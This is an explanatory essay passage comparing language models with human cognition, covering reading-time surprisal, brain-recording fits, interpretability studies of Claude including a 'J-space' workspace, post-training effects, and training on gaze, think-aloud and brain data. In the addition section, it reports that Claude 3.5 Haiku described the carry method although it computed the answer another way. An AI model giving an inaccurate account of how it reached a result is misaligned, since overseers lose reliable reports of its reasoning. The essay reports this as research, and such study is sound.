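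Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared how models and people learn in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). When a model trains on text, observation turns directly into behaviour, because the model becomes more likely to produce each word it encounters. People do not learn this way. A woman who has listened to her neighbour for years may be able to predict what he will say and still talk like herself. She copies people when she wants to, and she has to work out for herself which mouth movements produce the sounds.

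This is a real difference in how a skill is acquired, but two systems that learned differently could still end up using the same steps. Byrnes's point gives the most reason to doubt that a model has acquired people's reasons for speaking, since its training never involved wanting to say anything.

Both sides infer a process from a training objective. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a confusion of levels, because people are predictors of their next sensation in the same sense. We couldn't work out how a person does long division from that description. We need evidence about the finished models, and researchers have looked for it in reading times, brain recordings and the models' internals.

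### Reading times

Readers also anticipate words, so psychologists can compare a model's predictions with those of readers. The usual measure is surprisal, −log p(word), which is the same quantity as the model's training loss. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. People spend longer reading words with higher surprisal, and the extra time is roughly proportional to the surprisal. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds, readers should spend 16 milliseconds longer on the less probable word.

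For some years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that this trend had reversed among modern models, with the larger models in each of several families predicting text better but reading times worse. The larger models particularly underestimated the time people spend on names. Suppose a reader gives an obscure surname a chance of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits, while a large model trained on many articles about the person assigns it one in two, or 1 bit. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds of reading time, the model's estimate is 36 milliseconds too low. In later work, Oh and Schuler found that models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the problem was worst for rare words.

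Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect this kind of divergence. Past a certain point, getting better at predicting what people write made the models less like human readers.

Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). They took next-word probabilities from the middle layers of large models instead of the last layer, and these fitted human data as well as, or better than, the predictions of small models. Earlier layers tended to match quick measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and later layers matched slower ones. So a large model may pass through a stage that resembles a reader's expectations before it reaches a better prediction. However, large models have more layers to choose from, so their best layer is more likely to fit well by chance. Even a perfect fit would show only that the same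 words are hard to predict for a model and a reader, and the reasons could differ.

### Brain recordings

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2021. They gave 43 language models the same sentences that people had read or heard while researchers recorded the people's brain activity. As in the later tests of Centaur, they fitted a weighted sum of hidden units to the brain activity, then tested it on other sentences. In two of their datasets, the best model came close to the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

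Even untrained models, with random weights, predicted brain activity fairly well. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues explained this in 2024 by reanalysing the same recordings. Earlier studies had assigned sentences at random to the training and test sets, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in different sets. Brain activity changes slowly during a scan, so a feature that indicated only which sentences were close together in time predicted it better than the language models did.

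When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, the untrained models explained nothing that sentence length and position in the passage did not. In the recordings the researchers examined most closely, these two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the trained models' match. Sentence structure and the effect of context on meaning, which make language models interesting, added only a little.

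Later comparisons are also hard to interpret. According to Oh and Gobet, Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that larger base models match brain responses better and that post-training to follow instructions does not improve the match. But as with Centaur, a larger model may fit better simply because it has more variables.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Researchers can avoid fitted sums by tracing the steps inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and worked like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Later layers combined the two results to get 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

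When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had not used this method. It had presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but it had to develop its own way of producing an answer in a single pass through its layers.

People have trouble reporting their own methods too. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. But people who carry the 1 on paper really do carry it, whereas on this problem the model learned the description of the process from human writing but not the process itself. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can match both what people do and what they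 say about it while working differently.

### A workspace inside Claude

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), found a closer resemblance. The researchers looked, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for something similar to the workspace described by global workspace theory. That theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop, holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and specialised, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can report it.

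Their method starts from what the model could say. Let h be the list of numbers that a layer passes on. A small change in h alters the final layer's output for the current token and for later ones, and a table of derivatives records by how much. Averaging this table over a thousand pieces of text gives a matrix J. If W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, then the score of each word for h is approximately

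W × J × h

The averaging picks out words that the model is generally disposed to produce when h takes this form, even if it is not about to produce them. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the model's activity that a small number of these word directions can describe. J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70 per cent of similar questions. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, became prominent at successively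 deeper layers.

The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space.

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
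| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Removing the most active J-space directions barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero. These experiments change the variables and observe the effect, so they are much stronger evidence than a correlation with brain scans.

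Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on a draft, and they found many parallels with the human workspace but also several gaps. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly, so a faint image either reaches awareness or fades away. The draft had not shown that this happens in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other.

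A second concern was that the J-space holds about 25 active word directions at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of these words overlap in meaning, and a further analysis put the number of separate ideas at about six. The model performed only moderately worse when it held a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, whereas people find it very hard to do two demanding things at once.

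Other differences come from the architecture. Loops of activity sustain a thought in the human brain, but within one pass a language model's activity only moves forward, from layer to layer. The model can retrieve what it computed for any earlier token, so it has less need to keep information active. Human thought also includes images and planned movements, while the J-space consists of words. This difference may come partly from the method, which can only find what the model's vocabulary has words for. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which may explain why swaps of number words often failed.

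Dehaene and Naccache helped create the theory for which their commentary assesses evidence, so the commentary is not a fully independent check. Other scientists dispute the theory. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results concern models that only Anthropic can inspect in full.

Even if the resemblance is as close as it seems, it may not have come from human writing. Both teams suggest that different learning systems arrive at a workspace because it is useful for flexible reasoning. In that case the model did not recover the workspace from our texts, just as ALVINN did not need a driver to develop detectors for road edges. Testing whether a similar network also develops a workspace when trained on data that no person produced, such as games between chess programs, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

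### What post-training changes

Most comparisons of language models with human behaviour have used post-trained models, the only kind most people know. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared post-trained models with their base models on Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. In one of its tasks, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and decide whether each is an English word. Nearly every base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version.

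They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small but consistent. In successive generations of the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. According to Binz and colleagues, other researchers have found that base models also predict reading times better than instruction-trained ones do.

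Post-training often uses rewards, which can override what a model learned from people, as they can in a driving network. A standard formula shows how. Suppose that the training rewards good answers and also penalises the model for straying from the base model. If the base model gives answer a the probability π₀(a), and the answer earns a reward r(a), the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

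where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but the right answer is 5p. Suppose that 60 per cent of people give the wrong answer, and that the base model matches them exactly. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and a β of 0.2, the probability of "5p" rises from 0.4 to 0.99. The average loss on people's answers goes from 0.67 to 2.77.

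The model's most likely answer has also changed, from the one most people give to the correct one, which most people miss. Binz and colleagues found signs of this. After post-training, the models' favoured answers matched people's choices less often. The match would have stayed the same if post-training had only made the models more certain of the answers they already favoured. The gap was largest in tasks involving language and reasoning, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models pick up from human text.

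Prompting does not easily restore a model's likeness to people. Binz and colleagues told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality and, where available, education and clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Further training to predict people's choices can help. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted choices in new tasks better than its base model did (d = 0.28).

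After such training, the rewards may explain a model's differences from people, and also its similarities, as with the driving networks. Testing the base model as well would help separate the influence of the rewards from that of the human writing, but developers do not always release it. Binz and colleagues could not get base models for the largest recent versions of Qwen.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the company that trained Claude, could compare the base model with the post-trained one. They found that the workspace was already present in the base model, but that the point of view of Claude's assistant character appeared only after post-training. When the post-trained model failed to suppress a thought as instructed, words such as "damn" became active in the J-space. A psychologist who had only the post-trained model might take this for a habit of self-criticism learned from human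 writers.

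## Adding eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings

Driving logs, records of laboratory choices and written text show what people did, but leave out most of what led up to it. Process data record what happens between input and action, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts or brain activity. Researchers now train some models on process data as well as actions, both to improve the models and to learn how people reach their decisions.

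### How a glance can separate two explanations

Mineault and colleagues explain the reasoning using three variables. X is the brain activity behind a piece of behaviour. It causes both Y, the data developers usually train on, and Z, other measurable traces they usually ignore, such as eye movements. Many different kinds of brain activity could have produced the same Y. Recording Z as well narrows the possibilities if Z contains information that Y does not.

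Bayes' rule tells us by how much. Take a driver on lanes 3.5 metres wide who either compares her distances to both lane markings or uses only the left one. Both rules give the same steering, so if we start with no preference between them, the log leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose that a driver who uses both markings glances at the right-hand one in 60 per cent of ten-second stretches. A driver who uses only the left marking does so in 15 per cent, perhaps to check for cyclists. One stretch with a glance changes the odds to

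(1/1) × (0.60/0.15) = 4

which is a probability of 80 per cent that she uses both markings. A stretch without a glance would lower it from 50 to 32 per cent. Three independent stretches with glances would raise the odds to 64 to 1.

The figures of 60 and 15 per cent are assumptions about where a driver looks when following each rule, and they can't be estimated from the steering log. A driver who sees the right-hand marking in her peripheral vision might use it constantly without ever looking directly at it. If both rules led to the same glances, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 however long the eye-tracker ran. That could easily happen if the rules differed only in the format of their representations, as Anderson's rival theories do.

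### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, and coming up with new explanations for puzzling facts. If someone notices that her plan is failing and silently starts again, a record of her behaviour may contain only the plan that worked.

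As part of their evidence, they examined 21 large brain-imaging datasets and found that most of the tasks involved vision or language, which AI systems have largely mastered. They also classified 37 benchmarks that developers had reported for three leading models of late 2025. Most tested abilities such as planning, where AI had made partial progress, and only two clearly tested abilities such as flexibility or social reasoning.

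The survey is good evidence that researchers have neglected these abilities, but not that behaviour contains little information about them. *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (Musall, Urai and colleagues, 2019) describes some simple ways to infer hidden states in animals. How long an animal waits after making a choice is related to its confidence, and its path through a virtual maze can reveal a change of mind.

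Mineault and colleagues also describe failures that seem strange to people. They asked three models to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but most often set up invalid positions, which ordinary chess software could have detected.

A second sign is how success declines on longer tasks. Let t80 and t50 be the lengths of task that a model completes 80 and 50 per cent of the time. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute, then

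t80/t50 = log(0.8)/log(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, so people's success falls off much more slowly. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people notice their errors and recover. However, a mixed group of experts and beginners would show the same pattern even if nobody corrected their errors, because the beginners would fail early and the experts would still finish the long tasks.

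The claim would be weakened if models acquired these abilities from more text and reinforcement learning, or if process data helped no more than ordinary behavioural data that cost the same. Mineault and colleagues call this an empirical question and propose collecting about 500 hours of data to test it. They chose that amount because neuroscientists have widely reused datasets of that size. Nobody knows how much data such training needs, so a negative result might only mean that 500 hours was too little.

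A positive result could also mislead, because process data can improve a model's performance without bringing its process closer to a person's. For example, a driving model trained to imitate people will drive better once it stops relying on the brake light, even if the cues it uses instead are not the ones people use.

### Training on where people look

Land and Lee found that drivers look at particular places in a bend, so their gaze might help a network learn which of several cues to use. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested whether gaze could reduce causal confusion. They recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator.

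For each frame, they made a map with a bright spot where the person was looking, and fainter spots for where she had looked just before and would look just after. They compared it with a map of how active the network's last convolutional layer was at each place in the image. The loss was

L = (loss on the person's action) + λ × (average squared difference between the maps)

where λ sets the importance of gaze. Training therefore penalised the network for being active where the person had not looked. Once trained, the network needed no eye-tracker.

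In one version of the games, the screen also showed the player's previous action, the false cue that de Haan and colleagues had used. The table gives the average gain in score over plain behavioural cloning.

| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games (%) | With the false cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | An extra input | −11.8 | −1.4 |
| GRIL | Something to predict along with the action | 5.2 | 12.8 |
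| OREO | None; hides whole objects at random in training | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | A target for the network's activity | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| GABRIL and OREO together | A target for the network's activity | 21.9 | 29.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure of 179 per cent, but this compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods. In normal games, GABRIL did no better than OREO, which uses no gaze data. Its advantage appeared with the false cue, as we would expect if people's gaze teaches the network to ignore that part of the screen. Gaze training only partly fixed the problem, since in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained clone scored lower with the false cue than a plain clone did without it.

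In the driving simulator, gaze training improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent in new weather and lighting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network with each method, and Codevilla's clones drove differently when only the random seed changed, so a gain of this size could be partly luck.

These are all gains in performance, and the scores do not measure whether a clone plays like the person. The researchers also threw out recordings in which the player was distracted or played badly, so the clones had few human lapses to copy. The gaze-trained network's activity matches human gaze better, but it was trained to do so. The gaze maps also include places the person looked at only after she had acted. A test of whether the clone and the person use the same process might remove an object from the screen and check whether both change their play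 in the same way.

### Thinking aloud

Gaze data show where people look but not how they interpret what they see. Researchers can also ask them, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do not know why they act as they do. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

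Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what people are asked to report. They held that people who say their thoughts as they occur are reporting what is in their short-term memory and can do so accurately, whereas people who explain a choice afterwards may be making up a plausible theory. Ericsson and Simon accepted that highly practised steps may leave nothing to report, which would explain why Bratko's students could not write down how they balanced a pole.

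Thinking aloud fell out of favour partly because transcripts take so long to analyse. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the analysis and had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 3, 5 and 12, for example, (5 − 3) × 12 × 1 works. Someone who says "5 minus 3 is 2" has moved from the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 12 to 1, 2 and 12. A language model turned each transcript into a graph of such moves, like the one Newell and Simon drew by hand.

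Two of the researchers took more than eight hours each, on average, to code 50 transcripts. The language model coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74, but its graphs matched the researchers' graphs less closely than the researchers' graphs matched each other.

Another 60 people played in silence, to test whether talking changes how people think. They solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 49 per cent for people who thought aloud, and were about seven seconds faster. Talking therefore seems to slow people down a little without changing which problems they find hard. The correlation between the two groups' success rates across problems was 0.79, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the talking group.

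It is harder to know what people leave out when they think aloud. Of 6,400 recordings, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the task. According to the graphs, 47 per cent of the people who failed problems that required division never tried it. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a main reason for the failures, but a person who silently considered division and rejected it would have produced the same graph.

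*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spoken thoughts change the process that researchers infer. It used the procedure of Rmus and colleagues, in which a language model writes cognitive models as code. The data came from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, the language model received either the choices alone or the choices with the transcript.

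Adding transcripts produced models that fitted held-out choices significantly better on average, but the fit improved for only 43 of the 72 people. It also changed the family of the best model for 50 people (69.4 per cent). Programs in one family work out an overall value for each gamble before comparing them, those in the second subtract one value from the other, and those in the third apply if-then rules.

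Xie and colleagues conclude that transcripts reveal mechanisms that behaviour alone cannot. The 69.4 per cent figure does not establish this, because they do not report how often two searches without transcripts would disagree. If the three families were equally common and each search picked one at random, the two results would differ 67 per cent of the time. Programs from different families can also make identical choices, because a softmax rule gives the same probabilities whether it receives two separate values or only their difference. Better controls would be giving the language model someone else's transcript, or testing the method on simulated people whose rule is known.

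Language models can also write imitation transcripts of people thinking aloud, which would be cheaper than recording real people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found such imitations too coherent, verbose and confident compared with what real students say.

### Speech models tuned on brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. It is also slow, typically producing one image every two seconds, in which time a speaker may say five words.

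In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used brain scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They added a layer to a speech model to predict a listener's brain activity from the model's output, then trained the model to reduce the prediction error. For two of the three kinds of model, this improved the prediction of new scans by about 30 per cent in brain regions that process meaning. The third kind, Whisper, did not improve significantly on this measure.

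All three speech models also did better on five of six other tasks, including recognising speech and identifying its sounds. The exception was recognising emotion. Neither training on scans in the wrong order nor further training on the audio alone helped, so the match between sound and scan mattered. But when Moussa and colleagues replaced the scans with the internal activity of text language models, the speech models still improved on the two tasks where brain scans had helped most. The scans may have helped by providing information about meaning, which text models can also provide.

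In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tested directly whether the tuned models had become more like people. In the brain, early auditory regions handle sound and later regions handle meaning. Before tuning, the models' middle layers best predicted activity in the later regions. After tuning, the last layers predicted it best, and they also became the best at identifying speech sounds. The early layers remained best at identifying basic acoustic features.

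This is evidence about the order of processing, but it is weaker than it looks. The training predicted brain activity from the models' output, and most of the brain data came from later regions, so the training itself pushed the last layers to match those regions. The tests on speech sounds are more independent because the training did not include them. If tuning made the models process speech more like people do, a tuned model should mishear the same words as a person in a noisy room, but Moussa and Toneva did not compare the models' mistakes with people's.

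Other work suggests that the models learn something general about brain responses. *BrainWavLM* (2025) trained another speech model on the same collection of scans, and the gains extended to people whose scans were not used in training. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that the benefit carries over to recordings of electrical activity from electrodes on the brain's surface (ECoG), which a quirk of the fMRI scanner could not explain.

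*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) deliberately made language models worse at predicting brain scans. One part of each model learned to predict the scans, while the rest was trained to make those predictions fail. Training also continued on ordinary text prediction. These models did worse across more than 200 language tests than models trained the same way with shuffled scans. The effect was clear for two kinds of model but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans and was inconsistent on the other.

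Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for competence in language. A simpler explanation is that brain activity depends on what words mean, so a model that has to discard everything related to the scans also discards some of the meaning. The result shows that brains and models share information, but they could use it differently.

### Whether the data have to come from a brain

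As early support for training on brain data, Mineault and colleagues also cite the finding that it makes image networks harder to fool. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) used recordings from the visual cortex of mice to train a network, encouraging it to respond similarly to images that had produced similar activity in the mice. The network became more robust to small changes designed to make it misclassify an image, but it remained far behind the best purpose-built defence, scoring 0.0034 on a measure where that defence scored 0.029. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports a similar outcome from experiments with human brain waves.

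Shuffling the recordings has given mixed results. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) reports that shuffled data did not give benefits similar to those from real data in the mouse experiment. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), shuffled monkey recordings improved accuracy as much as real ones, to within 0.4 per cent, but real ones improved robustness more. A gain in accuracy may therefore not require information about how the brain responds to particular images.

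Even the gain in robustness may not require brain recordings. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that images with similar pixels also tended to produce similar activity in the mouse data (a correlation of 0.83). They replaced the mouse data with a rule that the network should treat two images as alike if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, and as unrelated if it was between −0.8 and 0.8. This made the network about as robust as the mouse data had, and both versions failed against the same kind of attack.

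Robustness is also a doubtful sign that a network resembles a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, designed image changes to disrupt neurons in the visual systems of primates. The neurons were about as easy to disrupt as the units of networks trained to resist such changes, so making those networks even more robust could make them less like the neurons.

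Much of a driver's brain recording might repeat what the steering log already contains. Musall and colleagues report that when mice made decisions, their movements predicted neural activity on single trials better than the stimuli or their choices did. A driver's recording would probably also contain a lot about her hand movements. To study how she chose her path, researchers would first have to remove the activity that her movements predict, which might also remove some of the activity related to her decision.
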